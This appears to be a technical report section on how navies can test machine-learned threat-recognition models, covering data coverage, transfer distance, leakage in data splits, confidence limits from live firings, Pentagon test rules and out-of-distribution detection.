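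The researchers measured precision, the share of reported aircraft that were real, and recall, the share of real aircraft that the model found. Excluding a type of landscape or an hour of the day made a clear difference to both, with p-values between 0.0002 and 0.003. (A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least that large if the exclusion had no effect.) The evidence was weaker for image resolution, with p-values of 0.02 to 0.03, and for season, where the p-value fell below the usual threshold of 0.05 only for recall. The satellite's viewing angle had no detectable effect.

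With five factors and two measures there were ten tests, so a few low p-values could occur by chance. A common correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to 0.005. Only landscape and hour of day meet the lower threshold. The p-values also do not measure the size of each effect.

The result for viewing angle contrasts with Shaya's radar experiments, in which vehicle recognition failed at unfamiliar angles. The tasks and sensors differed, and an aircraft seen from above may look much the same from slightly to one side. A navy should therefore run this test on its own sensors instead of copying a list of factors from another project. The test leaves out one condition at a time, so it needs enough data from each. It can measure the effect of rain on known targets, but not that of a weapon nobody has recorded.

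### The dispute over whether coverage predicts errors

Some coverage measures count which parts of a neural network a test activates. Cody and colleagues describe a 2019 paper in which Li, Ma and others strongly criticised these measures. Li and colleagues argued that most of the possible combinations in such counts do not correspond to natural inputs, so covering more of them proves little. In their first experiments, they also found no correlation between a test set's coverage and the number of natural inputs the network got wrong.

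Cody and colleagues reply that set-difference coverage ignores unnatural combinations because it compares combinations in two real datasets. This answers the first objection well. They also say that their digit results disprove the finding of no correlation, but they measured simple properties of images instead of activity inside a network, so both results could be correct.

Their own experiment supports a broader version of the criticism. When they left out the map region, the correlation between coverage and error disappeared, because rotating a digit hardly affects its loops or amount of ink. A dataset could therefore have perfect coverage of a list of irrelevant factors. If a naval team recorded the time of day and the type of ship but not the sea state, it could not tell from its count that the data lacked rough weather.

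Cody and Freeman tried to make coverage less dependent on the choice of factors. They took six public datasets on subjects such as wine, rice and cancer, and used metric learning, which transforms data to move different classes further apart. They then compared the combinations in correctly and incorrectly classified examples. The best of three transformations separated the two groups better than the original data did in 10 of 18 cases, about equally well in 5 and worse in 3, all of which involved the rice data.

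These results are probably optimistic, because Cody and Freeman chose the best transformation after seeing the results and had fitted the transformations to all the data, including the test labels. They found larger differences between the two groups when the classifiers were more accurate. Group size may explain part of this, because an accurate classifier makes few errors and a smaller group contains fewer combinations, however easy the examples are. Even so, their evidence suggests that coverage can be related to errors in many kinds of data, and that developers should check this relationship for each model before relying on it.

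### How often each combination appears

In conventional software, one test with the right combination of conditions can expose a fault. A learned model usually needs repeated examples, as Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out, so a single recording of a drone in rough seas may have little influence on it. Under ordinary coverage, though, a combination counts as covered whether it appears in one recording or a thousand.

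Developers can instead require a minimum number of examples for each combination. For ship defence, they should count separate flights or encounters, because a few flights can produce thousands of measurements.

In a pilot study with several conventional learning methods, Lanus, Lee and colleagues found that uneven frequencies in the training data could raise or lower performance, and that adding more data did not necessarily remove the effect. Standard methods for ranking feature importance also failed to predict which imbalances would affect performance. Developers therefore have to train and compare models to find out what effect an imbalance has.

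Frequencies can also show how often a ship is likely to meet something new. Pal and Bhattacharya (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, apply a statistical method called Good-Turing estimation to this problem and test it on data from wearable motion sensors. The basic estimate is

probability that the next case is new ≈ number of combinations seen exactly once ÷ number of cases observed

Suppose a navy has recorded 200 encounters, and 12 combinations of conditions appear only once. Dividing 12 by 200 gives an estimate that about 6% of further encounters will involve a combination that is not in the data. The navy can calculate this without a complete list of possible combinations. But the estimate assumes that future encounters resemble past ones, so it applies to another month on the same patrol but not to the first day of a war.

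### Transfer distance

Coverage counts every missing combination equally, even if one occurs daily and another once in ten years. Transfer distance accounts for how often things occur. *Empirically Measuring Transfer Distance for System Design and Operation* (Cody, Adams and Beling, 2021) defines it as any measure of the difference between the probability distributions of the training data and the data encountered in use. The distance in Ben-David and colleagues' error bound is one such measure.

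One common choice is the Hellinger distance. If p_i and q_i are the shares of condition i in the two datasets, then

H = (1/√2) × √(sum of (√p_i − √q_i)²)

The Hellinger distance between two distributions is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. Suppose the training data are 60% calm, 40% moderate and 0% rough seas, while the ship meets 20%, 40% and 40%. The distance is about 0.50. If the ship instead meets 59%, 40% and 1%, the distance is only 0.07. Coverage is the same in both cases, because the training data lack one of the three sea states. The small distance correctly indicates that rough seas will have little effect on the model's average error, but the model could still fail if the ship is attacked in rough seas.

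Another choice is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the sum of p_i × log(p_i/q_i). It has no upper limit, and its value depends on which dataset comes first. In both examples, it is infinite if the ship's conditions come first, because the formula divides by the zero share of rough seas in training, but finite if the order is reversed, because the missing condition then contributes nothing. Anyone who reports a KL divergence therefore needs to state the order.

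Images have too many pixels to compare directly. Cody, Adams and Beling studied aircraft detection in California, using about 20,000 images from the south of the state and 12,000 from the north. They compressed each image with an autoencoder, reduced the result to two numbers, and fitted smooth probability distributions to batches of 100 images. Their detector, trained on southern images, was nearly 98% accurate in the south and nearly 85% in the north.

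The KL distance averaged 5.60 between two batches of southern images and 5.97 between a southern and a northern batch. That is a 7% rise, while the error rate rose roughly sevenfold, from 2% to 15%. Cody, Adams and Beling say the small change in distance matches a slight drop in accuracy, but elsewhere they call an increase in errors of this size a failure for defence work. An officer who saw only the two distances would have had little reason to expect that increase in errors.

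The distances were more informative after the researchers separated the detector's successes from its errors. Northern aircraft that it recognised had a distance of 0.94 from southern aircraft, compared with 1.99 for those it missed. This comparison helps to explain the errors, but it requires correct labels, which a ship would not have when it arrived in new waters.

Another of their experiments is more relevant to ship defence. The team studied a hydraulic actuator, a machine that turns fluid pressure into movement, before and after engineers took it apart and rebuilt it. A classifier that had recognised damage with 98% accuracy did only slightly better than guessing after the rebuild. The Hellinger distance between readings from before and after the rebuild was 0.22 for the healthy machine and 0.54 for the damaged one. In normal service, engineers would have plenty of readings from healthy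 machines and few from damaged ones, so they would greatly underestimate the change.

A navy can easily compare ordinary traffic, such as airliners and fishing boats, between two places, but threats such as missiles may differ much more between training and use. A single distance calculated over all the data can hide that difference. In the actuator data, for example, the overall distance fell from 0.41 to 0.22 as the assumed share of damaged readings fell from 60% to 0.1%, because the large change in the rare class had little weight. Estimates also took 300 to 350 readings from the rebuilt machine to settle, and a navy is likely to have far fewer examples of a new weapon.

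### Nagy's checks on a model's inputs

Coverage and transfer distance can describe the conditions around a target, but a model also depends on which inputs it receives. A data link may fail, or a sensor may detect nothing. Nagy (2021), in *Increasing Confidence in Machine Learned (ML) Functional Behavior*, proposes ways to check that the training data prepare a model for missing inputs. The Naval Ordnance Safety and Security Activity, the US Navy office responsible for weapons safety, funded the work.

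Nagy developed the checks on a simulated delivery service rather than a weapon. In the simulation, trucks carried robots that took packages to their recipients. The project had five classes, such as loading a truck and delivering a package, and 17 attributes, the pieces of information that a model receives. A random generator produced 15,000 simulations. The project let the team try out the procedures safely, but it provides no evidence that a good result on the checks would reduce errors aboard a ship.

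The Training Set Alignment Test (TSAT) measures how well a model's training data match the priorities of its mission. Experts first rank the attributes by their importance to the mission. Developers then rank them by how often they occur in the training data, and a weighted calculation scores the agreement between the two rankings. One example from the delivery project scored 8.3 out of 10. Nagy recommends rejecting anything below 5 and, in a 2022 guide, suggests that 7.5 might be a reasonable requirement.

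A score of 8.3 may be only slightly better than a random ranking would get. Nagy compares the calculation to a matched filter, a signal-processing method that multiplies two sets of values and adds up the products. If the test does this with grades from 1 to 17 and divides by the highest possible total, a random ranking would score 7.7 out of 10 on average. An exactly reversed ranking, the worst possible, would score 5.4, which is still above the minimum of 5. A navy should therefore find out what random rankings score before it sets a threshold.

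The second check, the Source to Attribute Ratios matrix (StAR-n), sorts attributes into primary ones, which the model normally relies on, and secondary or further groups that can serve as backups. For each class, developers calculate two ratios:

σ = number of primary attributes ÷ number of all attributes

δ = number of examples with primary attributes ÷ number of all examples

If a drone class has ten attributes, six of them primary, and 800 of its 1,000 examples contain primary attributes, then σ is 0.6 and δ is 0.8. Developers plot this point on a ten-by-ten grid with green, yellow and red zones. A class in the green zone requires basic evidence about the data and the model's success rate. Yellow also requires an explanation of how the model will handle the unexpected, and red requires a plan for supervising it. In the delivery project, two classes fell in the green zone, two in the yellow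 and one in the red. Each project sets its own zones, so a green result means only that the data match what its planners asked for.

Nagy's guide adds tables for missing and sparse data. In this usage, data are missing when an input fails, for example when software rejects a ship's reported speed of 1,000 knots. They are sparse when the sensor works but has nothing to report. For each class, the tables set targets for the number of sources, attributes and examples, how often each group of attributes appears in the examples, and the model's success rate with different groups. Developers fill in a matching set of tables with the actual figures and compare the two.

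These tables are the most useful of the three checks because their required success rates force developers to measure how the model performs without its main inputs. Tables that covered only one failed input at a time would not show how the model performs when several fail at once, as they did aboard USS Gettysburg.

### How a high score can hide a gap

A training dataset can get a perfect TSAT score and still lack an essential combination of inputs. Suppose experts rank radar tracks first, infrared images second and radio signals third. Two datasets each have 100 examples, of which 80 include a radar track, 60 an infrared image and 40 a radio signal, so the order of frequency in both matches the experts' ranking.

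In one dataset, the 20 examples without a radar track all have both an infrared image and a radio signal. In the other, the 20 examples without a radar track have only an infrared image. The second dataset therefore has no example of a radio signal without a radar track, as happens in one of the invented engagements described earlier, where a radio receiver picks up a missile that the radar display has hidden. The test gives both datasets the same score because it counts each input separately.

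The ratio matrix might not reveal the difference either. If radar is the only primary input, both datasets have a σ of 1/3 and a δ of 0.8. The tables could show the gap only if someone had included a row for that mix of inputs. Counting pairs reveals it automatically, because "no radar track, radio signal present" is one of the possible pairs.

A dataset can also pass all three of Nagy's checks without covering the expected weather. If it was recorded entirely on calm days, it may still have every input in the right proportion, because a radar measures speed and height even when the sea is flat. Developers who use these checks should therefore combine them with a count of conditions such as sea state and background.

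### Whether the Navy uses these measures

There is no public sign that the US Navy requires any of Nagy's three measures. Nagy hoped that developers would use them as evidence for the board that reviews the safety of Navy weapons, but the 2022 guide carries a disclaimer that its views are not official policy. The guide also states that the Pentagon had no policies, guidelines or tools to ensure the reliability of AI during development. In 2023 a speaker told the NDIA, a US defence industry association, that the Pentagon's main system-safety standard contained no guidance on machine learning and was under revision.

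Nagy's slides list the three measures among 14 proposed tasks, with five levels of confidence based on how many tasks a project completes. The lowest level, "minimally confident", includes none of the three measures, so a project at that level would not have to use them even if the Navy adopted the whole scheme.

The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, supported Lanus and Freeman's work on combinatorial coverage, and its staff attended a workshop on these methods in September 2024, according to NIST. The publication list in Virginia Tech's *Data Assurance for AI Test and Evaluation* includes two 2024 articles on testing AI in the *Naval Engineers Journal*. Naval Sea Systems Command, which buys and maintains the Navy's ships, funded the work on transfer distance. This shows official interest in the measures, but not that anyone has applied them to a threat-recognition model aboard a warship.

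*Evaluation of an assurance framework for naval electro-optic-based machine learning applications* (Murali, 2026) describes a safety framework for models that use naval cameras and infrared sensors. Murali, a safety engineer at Thales, included a method for identifying hazards that arise when a working system operates in an unsuitable environment.

A Navy programme could adopt Nagy's checks without waiting for a general rule, because the guide presents them as documents that a buyer can demand in a contract. Some programmes may already use them, but such contracts are often not public.

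## Testing on withheld scenarios and in live firings

A table of conditions can show that a model's training data lack rough seas, but testers have to measure how many missiles the model would miss there. Their result depends heavily on which recordings they kept out of the training data.

### How a random split leaks

Developers often pick 80% of their labelled examples at random for training and test on the rest. This works well if the examples are independent, but measurements from the same flight are not. In the earlier example of 20 recorded approaches, each lasting 90 seconds, the radar made 10 measurements a second, so a typical test measurement has neighbours a tenth of a second before and after it. The chance that at least one of them is in the training set is 1 − 0.2², or 96%. A missile at 300 m/s moves only 30 m between measurements, so the model has nearly always trained on an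 almost identical measurement with the same label.

This is a form of leakage, in which information about the test answers reaches the model during training. Suppose ten of the 20 flights were by missiles and ten by light aircraft, and the model learned only to tell the flights apart, perhaps by slow changes in the receiver's noise. It would score nearly 100% after a random split, because the training data included the label for every flight. On flights kept entirely out of training, it would be right about half the time.

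Leakage can also be indirect. An engineer might adjust a simulator until it reproduces a test flight, then train the model on the simulator's output. Testing many times on the same data causes a similar problem. Suppose a team builds 20 versions of a model, each of which is right in 80% of all scenarios, and tests them on the same 50 scenarios. If the versions make independent mistakes, the best one will score about 90% by luck, and the team will probably choose it.

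### Withholding whole scenarios

Testers can prevent the first kind of leakage by withholding everything that belongs together. How much they withhold determines what a good score can show:

| Withheld from training | What a good score supports | What training and test may still share |
|---|---|---|
| Whole flights | Recognising another flight in the same trial | Weather, place, sensor and target type |
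| A sea area | Working in other waters | Sensor and target type |
| A sensor | Moving the model to another ship | Place and target type |
| A threat type | Recognising a weapon that nobody recorded | Weather, place and sensor |

Shaya's vehicle-recognition networks scored 97% in familiar scenes and 23% in new ones, a drop that testing only on familiar scenes would have missed. Cody, Adams and Beling's aircraft detector lost only about 13 points when moved to a new region. A navy therefore cannot correct its own random-split score by subtracting the drop measured in somebody else's experiment.

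A model may score lower on a withheld condition because it lacked training data for that condition or because the condition is harder. To separate the two causes, testers can retrain the model without the condition, as in the exclusion tests that Lanus and Freeman describe, and compare its score with that of a model trained on the condition.

If a model trained without rain misses 20% of missiles in rain, and one trained with rain misses 15%, the missing data account for only 5 percentage points of the miss rate. More recordings in rain might remove those 5 points, but removing the other 15 may require a better sensor.

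Testers can repeat the procedure, withholding a different day or sea area each time. They should report the worst result as well as the average. Scores of 95%, 96%, 94%, 97% and 58% in five sea areas average 88%, but a ship operating in the fifth area should expect performance closer to 58%.

### How live firings support a simulation

Navies already test ship self-defence with very little live data. They fire a few surrogate targets at a ship, use the results to check a simulation, and then run many more attacks in the simulation. These tests cover the whole combat system, but the same approach could test a threat-recognition model within it.

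A crewed ship cannot safely face some of these firings at close range, so the US Navy uses its remotely operated test ship, the former destroyer Paul F. Foster. *Navy Shipbuilding* (2026), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, describes how the Navy validates its simulations with data from this ship, crewed ships or both. Engineers can reproduce a live firing in the simulation and compare, for example, when the radar detected the target and when the interceptor reached it. If the simulation matches the firing well enough, officials can accredit it, meaning they approve it for a stated purpose.

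The simulation's main result is the probability of raid annihilation, the chance that a ship defeats every missile in an attack. If a ship has a 95% chance of stopping each missile and the outcomes are independent, its chance of stopping all four missiles in a raid is 0.95⁴, or 81%. Estimating such figures for many weapons and situations takes far more attacks than a navy can stage. DOT&E acknowledged in 2022 that cost and safety prevent the Navy from covering the range of threats and scenarios with live tests alone.

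DOT&E's *DDG 1000 Zumwalt-Class Destroyer* lists four live missile-firing exercises in fiscal year 2024, along with simulation runs. The Navy's testers completed the simulated raids in May 2025. These covered more scenarios than the live firings, but DOT&E was still working with the testers on how to use the simulation appropriately.

Testing on the carrier Gerald R. Ford is further behind. The Navy planned live firings aboard the ship for early 2025, partly to validate its simulation, but unplanned maintenance prevented them. According to DOT&E's *CVN 78 Gerald R. Ford-Class Nuclear Aircraft Carrier*, part of the office's report for fiscal year 2025, the Navy had not rescheduled them. The simulation for the Aegis combat system is still in development, according to DOT&E's *Aegis Modernization Program*. The Navy expects to accredit it for the newest version of Aegis, Baseline 10, in fiscal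 year 2028.

Data from one ship may not help to validate the simulation of another. The Navy had planned to use ten live-fire events from the Zumwalt programme to check how the Ford simulation represents a radar that both ships carry. It then modified the Zumwalt radar, and DOT&E reported that the events could no longer be used for that purpose. Ford's own firings will have limited value for later carriers, which have different radars. Developers should likewise not assume that a learned model will work equally well before and after a radar modification.

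The test ship may not last, as it is nearly 50 years old and has not been in dry dock since 2012. Maintenance officials told GAO that low-pressure water had blown a hole in one of its tanks during cleaning. The Navy expects to retire the ship in fiscal year 2029 and has not chosen a replacement. A study had identified five destroyers as candidates, but in October 2024 the Secretary of the Navy extended their service lives.

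Navy acquisition officials told GAO that they have no requirement for a test ship after 2029. Operational testers think one will still be needed, because crewed ships would be at risk and simulations would need live data. The testers have the stronger case, since the requirement is missing partly because newer programmes have not yet reached the stage of setting one.

Good simulations can reduce the need for live tests. GAO describes a Navy simulation model that at least halved the number of live tests needed for its purpose, but it took decades of steady funding and extensive data collection. Testing a learned model also requires a more detailed simulation than some conventional tests do. To test a model that classifies infrared images, engineers have to generate realistic images, including clutter and sensor noise. If they use the simulator that produced the training data, its errors will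 appear in both training and testing, and the model may score well by relying on them.

### What a few successful firings can prove

Suppose testers give a model the sensor data from n independent firings and it recognises the threat every time. If its true miss rate is p, the probability of that result is (1 − p)ⁿ. By the usual standard of 95% confidence, testers can rule out any miss rate that would make the result less than 5% likely. The highest rate they cannot rule out is

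p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Firings without a miss | Highest miss rate not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | Just under 1% |

After 30 firings without a miss, the true miss rate could still be almost one in ten. Showing with 95% confidence that it is below 1% takes 299 firings without a miss. For larger samples with no misses, the upper limit on the miss rate at that confidence is about 3 divided by the number of firings.

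With one miss in 30 firings, the upper limit on the miss rate rises to about 15%. Showing a rate below 1% with one miss takes 473 firings. Testers should set the number of firings before they start, because if they keep going after a miss until the figures look good, the stated confidence will be too high.

The calculation also assumes that the firings are independent. Five on the same afternoon share the same weather, sea and radar settings, so one unsuitable setting could affect them all. A common approximation for the effective number of firings is

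n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

where m is the number of firings per day and r is the correlation between results on the same day. Thirty firings spread over six days, with a correlation of 0.5, are worth only about 10 independent ones. The upper limit is then 26% instead of 9.5%. Replaying the same recordings through the model adds nothing to this number, although replays are useful for comparing two versions of a model.

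Testers can run thousands of simulated raids. If a model recognised the threat in all of 10,000 independent simulated attacks, the 95% upper confidence limit on its miss rate would be about 0.03%, but only for attacks like those in the simulator. A few live firings may not show that the simulator is wrong. If the miss rate is 2% in simulation but 10% in reality, there is still a 66% chance that four live firings would produce no misses. Testers would learn more from each firing if they also compared detection times and signal strengths with those in the simulator, rather than only checking whether the model was right.

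False alarms are easier to test because a navy can record harmless tracks in ordinary traffic. About 3,000 independent harmless tracks without a false alarm would show a rate below 0.1%. That rate could still mean many false alarms on patrol, where threats are extremely rare. Live firings provide little evidence about false alarms because planners clear civilian traffic from the range.

### Why one surrogate says little about other threats

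The upper limit for the miss rate applies only to threats and conditions like those in the test. Suppose half the missiles a ship will face resemble the surrogate and half belong to a type that nobody has tested. After 30 firings without a miss, the model might still miss 9.5% of the first type and all of the second, so the limit on its overall miss rate is about 55%. Even 299 firings without a miss would lower that limit only to about 50%. A few firings with a second kind of target would be much more informative.

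In April 2016 the US Navy held a missile-firing exercise on its test ship to check the combat system of the amphibious ship USS America. DOT&E's *Ship Self-Defense (LHA(6))* concluded from the results to date that USS America had some ability to defend itself against older anti-ship missiles. Its performance against newer ones would remain undetermined until the Navy could complete the simulation.

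Realistic targets are still scarce. According to *Test and Evaluation Resources*, from DOT&E's report for fiscal year 2025, the Navy's supersonic target, the GQM-163, needs more realistic manoeuvres and a longer range. Both it and the subsonic BQM-177 need better electronic-warfare equipment to imitate threats correctly. The Navy also needs a way to test against missiles that change from subsonic to supersonic flight. It is working on some of these improvements. In fiscal year 2025, a separate Pentagon agency flew a hypersonic target in a test mission for the first time.

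Simulation cannot easily make up for the missing targets, because it also needs reliable information about enemy weapons. DOT&E reports that recent shipboard electronic warfare programmes had only two threat models that the intelligence community had validated for operational tests.

A learned model adds another difficulty, because the same surrogate may appear in both its training data and its test. The model could then recognise the surrogate by a feature the enemy missile lacks, and every firing would still count as a success. If developers have recordings of two surrogates, they can train on one and test on the other. Failure would be a useful warning, and success would be encouraging, though two American-built targets may resemble each other more than either resembles the enemy's missile.

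### Whether to train on live data or save them for tests

Every live recording is valuable for both training and testing, but a firing that developers have used for training can no longer provide an independent test. When live data are limited, Nagy recommends prioritising testing and possibly reserving all the data for it. Testers should select test data at random from a pool that developers have neither used nor seen.

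Nagy's work supports this advice because it identifies unrealistic background noise in synthetic data as a main cause of poor performance after deployment. Testing on live recordings can reveal this problem in a model trained on simulated attacks, but if the live recordings are used for training and the simulated attacks for testing, the problem may stay hidden until the model is in service.

When selecting data at random, testers should choose whole firings, or preferably whole days, because choosing individual measurements would cause the leakage described earlier. Nagy also suggests using blockchain technology to keep a tamper-resistant record of who has had access to the data. An ordinary access log might be enough if an independent office controls it.

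Setting aside all the live data for testing can make the model worse, because even a few real examples can greatly improve training on synthetic data, as Liiv and colleagues found. Using some of the live data for training may weaken the test relatively little. If a navy has 30 independent firings and gives developers 10 of them, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is 14% after 20 successes, instead of 9.5% after 30. That may be worthwhile if the 10 firings greatly improve the model. A navy with only four firings has little to divide, and Nagy's advice is then hard to improve on.

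A navy could also release test recordings to developers after each round of testing, then use new firings for the next round. This resembles service at sea, where a model trained on past attacks has to handle future ones. But the approach depends on regular firings, which can easily be cancelled, as the series aboard Ford was.

Such testing also depends on keeping the recordings. A senior official at a Navy warfare center told GAO that programmes mostly treat test data as single-use, with little thought for its later value. Another center spends heavily to store important data on hard drives in warehouses. An old firing that no developer has seen could serve as a new test at almost no cost, if somebody can find the recording and the sensor has not changed.

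### What the Pentagon's rules require

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* took effect in December 2024 and sets rules for operational tests, which assess whether a system works in realistic conditions. It focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, so it fits a typical threat-recognition model. It does not cover reinforcement learning or generative AI.

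The manual divides data into four sets:

| Dataset | Purpose | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Teaching the model | Testers may not use it to judge operational performance |
| Validation | Checking learning and adjusting the training settings | Comes from the same population as the training data |
| Test | Assessing the finished model | Developers and testers share it |
| Independent test | Judging operational performance | Developers may not see it, and it may not contain any example from the other sets |

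The independent test set must represent real operations and allow for erroneous inputs. It must include both familiar examples and new ones from outside the training distribution, and it may contain real data, synthetic data or both. It should also grow over time, and testers will then need to report results on the old and new parts separately. Otherwise, they could not tell whether a lower score came from a worse model or a harder test.

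The ban on shared examples does not by itself prevent leakage between neighbouring measurements. Two radar measurements taken a tenth of a second apart are different examples, so a team could put one in the training set and the other in the test set and still technically comply. The requirement for unfamiliar examples makes such leakage less likely to mislead anybody, but the manual does not tell testers to withhold whole flights, sea areas or threat types. It also sets no minimum number of unfamiliar scenarios or live firings. A navy programme could add these requirements to its own test plan.

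Programme managers must also give testers access to the training data, its metadata and the model's technical specifications. Test plans must describe how the training and validation data relate to the test data, for instance in provenance and coverage of expected conditions. They must also identify which data are real and which are synthetic, and explain when and how often developers retrain the model, including during test events. The manual suggests judging whether a test is adequate partly by how much its data differ from the training data and whether they contain the combinations of conditions found in operations.

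Testers must also evaluate the model as part of the complete system, including the people who use it. Compressing the model to run on a destroyer's hardware may have changed its behaviour, so testers cannot rely only on a good score from a developer's computer.

The manual applies to the Pentagon and its services, so an allied navy that buys an American model would need its own rules or a contract to get similar access to the training data. The American rules may also change. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) announced plans to re-examine and overhaul the Pentagon's policies and manuals on testing, as part of an effort to deliver weapons faster.

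The same report shows that existing requirements are hard to meet even for conventional systems. DOT&E assessed the testing in 26 system evaluations across the Pentagon that year and judged it fully adequate in 16. Shortcomings in the others included inadequate simulations, too little data and tested systems that did not represent those in service. DOT&E also rejected one detailed test plan and one overall test strategy because they lacked the resources to validate their simulations.

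## Recognising unfamiliar inputs at sea and updating the model

No test programme can include every condition a ship will meet, so the crew need a warning when a model's inputs stop resembling its training data. Out-of-distribution detection provides this warning while the model is running. The open-set classifiers described earlier look for new kinds of object, but out-of-distribution detection must also cover unfamiliar conditions, because a familiar missile in strange weather can also mislead a model. The warning helps only if it arrives in time to act on and leads to a better decision than the model's own output would have.

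### Ways to flag a strange contact

The simplest method flags any contact for which the classifier's highest confidence score falls below a threshold. It misses mistakes the classifier makes with high confidence, like those described earlier.

Other detectors measure the distance between a new contact's internal features and those of the training examples. These features are the list of numbers that a neural network computes from an input before assigning it a class. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) compares many detectors on five collections of unfamiliar photographs. Plain confidence scores had an average AUROC of 0.82 and a common distance method averaged 0.67, where guessing scores 0.5. The distance method ranged from 0.49 on one collection to 0.90 on another, so a good result on one kind of unfamiliar input does not guarantee a good result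 on another.

Developers can also train several models from different random starting points and flag the contacts on which their outputs differ. The outputs tend to agree where the models had plenty of training examples and can differ more elsewhere. Five models need about five times the computing, and all five may make the same mistake. *Von Mises Based Uncertainty Quantification for Closely Spaced Automotive Radar Targets* (2026) tests what appears to be such an ensemble on car-radar data with missing receiver channels and added noise. That method's AUROC was 0.941 to 0.959, against 0.974 to 0.991 for a rival method. These are good scores for detecting a damaged radar, but they do not show that either method would detect a new weapon.

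In an operating-envelope check, software compares the present sea state, background and radar settings with the conditions the model is meant for, or with the combinations in its training data, as Lanus and Freeman propose. This check can warn a crew hours before an attack, as soon as the ship enters rough coastal water. Because it does not examine the contact itself, it cannot flag a new drone on a calm day. A ship inside the envelope can also meet something the model has not learned well, like the rare road sign in Hodge and colleagues' example.

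### A nearest-neighbour detector, step by step

Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025), in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, tested a distance method called deep k-nearest neighbours. The team came mainly from US Navy and Air Force laboratories. The method has five steps:

1. Pass n reference examples through the network and record the features φ(x) of each.
2. Divide each list of features by its length, z = φ(x) ÷ ‖φ(x)‖, so that all of them have length 1.
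3. For each reference example, find the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour among the others.
4. Sort these distances and take the one at position (1 − α) × n as the threshold T, where α is the share of familiar inputs that the developers are willing to flag by mistake.
5. Treat a new contact in the same way, and flag it if the distance from its z to the k-th nearest reference example is greater than T.

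With 10,000 reference examples and an α of 1%, the threshold T is the 9,900th smallest distance. Suppose the network has only two features and a new contact gives (3, 4). Dividing by the length, 5, gives a z of (0.6, 0.8). If k is 1 and the nearest reference example lies at (0.8, 0.6), the distance is √(0.2² + 0.2²), or about 0.28. If T is 0.10, the detector flags the contact because the distance is above the threshold. A navy that has no examples of unfamiliar objects can still use this method, because developers don't need them to set the threshold.

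Rainey and colleagues trained networks on simulated radar images of ten types of land vehicle, after adding heavy noise to the images. They then examined four of the networks on other images, with α at 1%:

| Test images | Flagged | Classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| New simulated images with the same noise | 1.3–1.6% | 94–96% |
| Simulated images without the noise | 48–92% | 91–99% |
| Real images from similar angles | 16–32% | 69–87% |
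| Real images from a steeper angle | 82–96% | 26–81% |
| Photographs of small objects, or pure noise | 100% | No correct label exists |

The detector flagged close to its target of 1% of familiar images and every photograph, but it also flagged up to 92% of the noise-free simulated images, which the networks classified very well. At the steeper angle, the network with the most flags was also the most accurate. Rainey and colleagues conclude that flags are a poor substitute for measuring error. Ferreira and colleagues likewise argue that, for safety monitors in general, an input's familiarity does not reliably show whether it is safe.

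The flags still gave some warning of errors. On real images from similar angles, all four networks were about 10 to 24 percentage points less accurate on flagged images than on unflagged ones. But the flagged images contained only 23% to 56% of the errors, depending on the network, so a crew who trusted every unflagged label would have accepted the rest.

### False alarms over real sea clutter

Radar engineers can train a model without missile recordings by using only echoes from the sea and treating anything unfamiliar as a possible target. In *Out-of-Distribution Radar Detection with Complex VAEs*, Rouzoumka, Pinsolle and colleagues (2026) trained a network to compress and reconstruct echoes that contained no target. The network reconstructs unfamiliar echoes less accurately, so the reconstruction error can be used as a detection score.

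The researchers set the threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate and tested the network on modelled targets in two recordings of real clutter off South Africa. The network did worse than a conventional detector on unprocessed data. They then adjusted each echo for the strength and correlation of the clutter around it, and combined the network with the conventional detector. On one recording, the combination could detect 80% of targets when their echoes were 1 to 2 decibels weaker, or had about 20% to 37% less power, than the conventional detector needed for the same detection rate. On the other, the gain was 0.5 to 1 decibel at intermediate detection rates.

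Even a 1% false-alarm rate produces many alarms. The recordings divided the range into 96 cells, so the detector would raise about one false alarm each time it examined them all. Tracking software would discard many of these, because a spike of clutter seldom moves like a missile.

AUROC scores can hide this burden because they average over all thresholds, whereas a ship has to use one. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for learned control systems, therefore also measures how many normal inputs a detector flags when its threshold is low enough to catch 95% of abnormal ones. Some detectors with a useful AUROC for particular kinds of anomaly did poorly overall on this measure.

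Buyers should also ask whether a false-alarm rate is per check, per contact or per watch. If software checks each contact once a second for ten minutes, with an independent 1% chance of a false flag each time, it will flag 99.8% of harmless contacts at least once. The real share would be lower because successive checks resemble one another, but a rate per contact or per watch would still be much more useful to the crew than a rate per check.

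### Noticing that conditions have changed

A hundred contacts may each look slightly odd without any crossing the threshold for flagging an input as unfamiliar. Together they may show that the ship has entered new conditions or that a sensor is failing. Hindy and colleagues use a sequential test to detect this kind of change.

They train a second network to tell older recordings from recent ones. If nothing has changed, it can do no better than a coin toss. After n guesses, of which S are correct, the test calculates

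M = e^S ÷ (0.5 + 0.5e)^n

Each correct guess multiplies M by about 1.46 and each wrong one by about 0.54. When right and wrong guesses are equally likely, these factors average to 1, so the expected next value of M is its present value. This makes M a martingale, like a gambler's money in a fair game. M starts at 1, and the chance that it ever reaches 100 without a real change is at most 1%, so Hindy and colleagues raise the alarm at 100.

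In a simulation of the camera-guided aircraft mentioned earlier, the alarm came after an average of 15 runs along the runway when the camera degraded and 22 when the airport was new. An older martingale method took 38 and 63 runs. Neither method raised a false alarm in the experiment. Hindy and colleagues could tell a degraded camera from a new airport by running one test on the images and another on the system's outputs.

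This test is too slow to help against a single attack. Even if every guess is correct, M reaches only about 95 after 12 contacts, so the alarm takes at least 13. One missile supplies one contact, and in the earlier example it arrives 92 seconds after crossing the radar horizon. Counting each radar measurement of the missile separately would not help, because neighbouring measurements are nearly identical, so the 1% guarantee would no longer hold. A ship that met 20 new contacts an hour might get the alarm in about an hour, which is soon enough to detect unfamiliar inputs near a new coast on the way to a fight.

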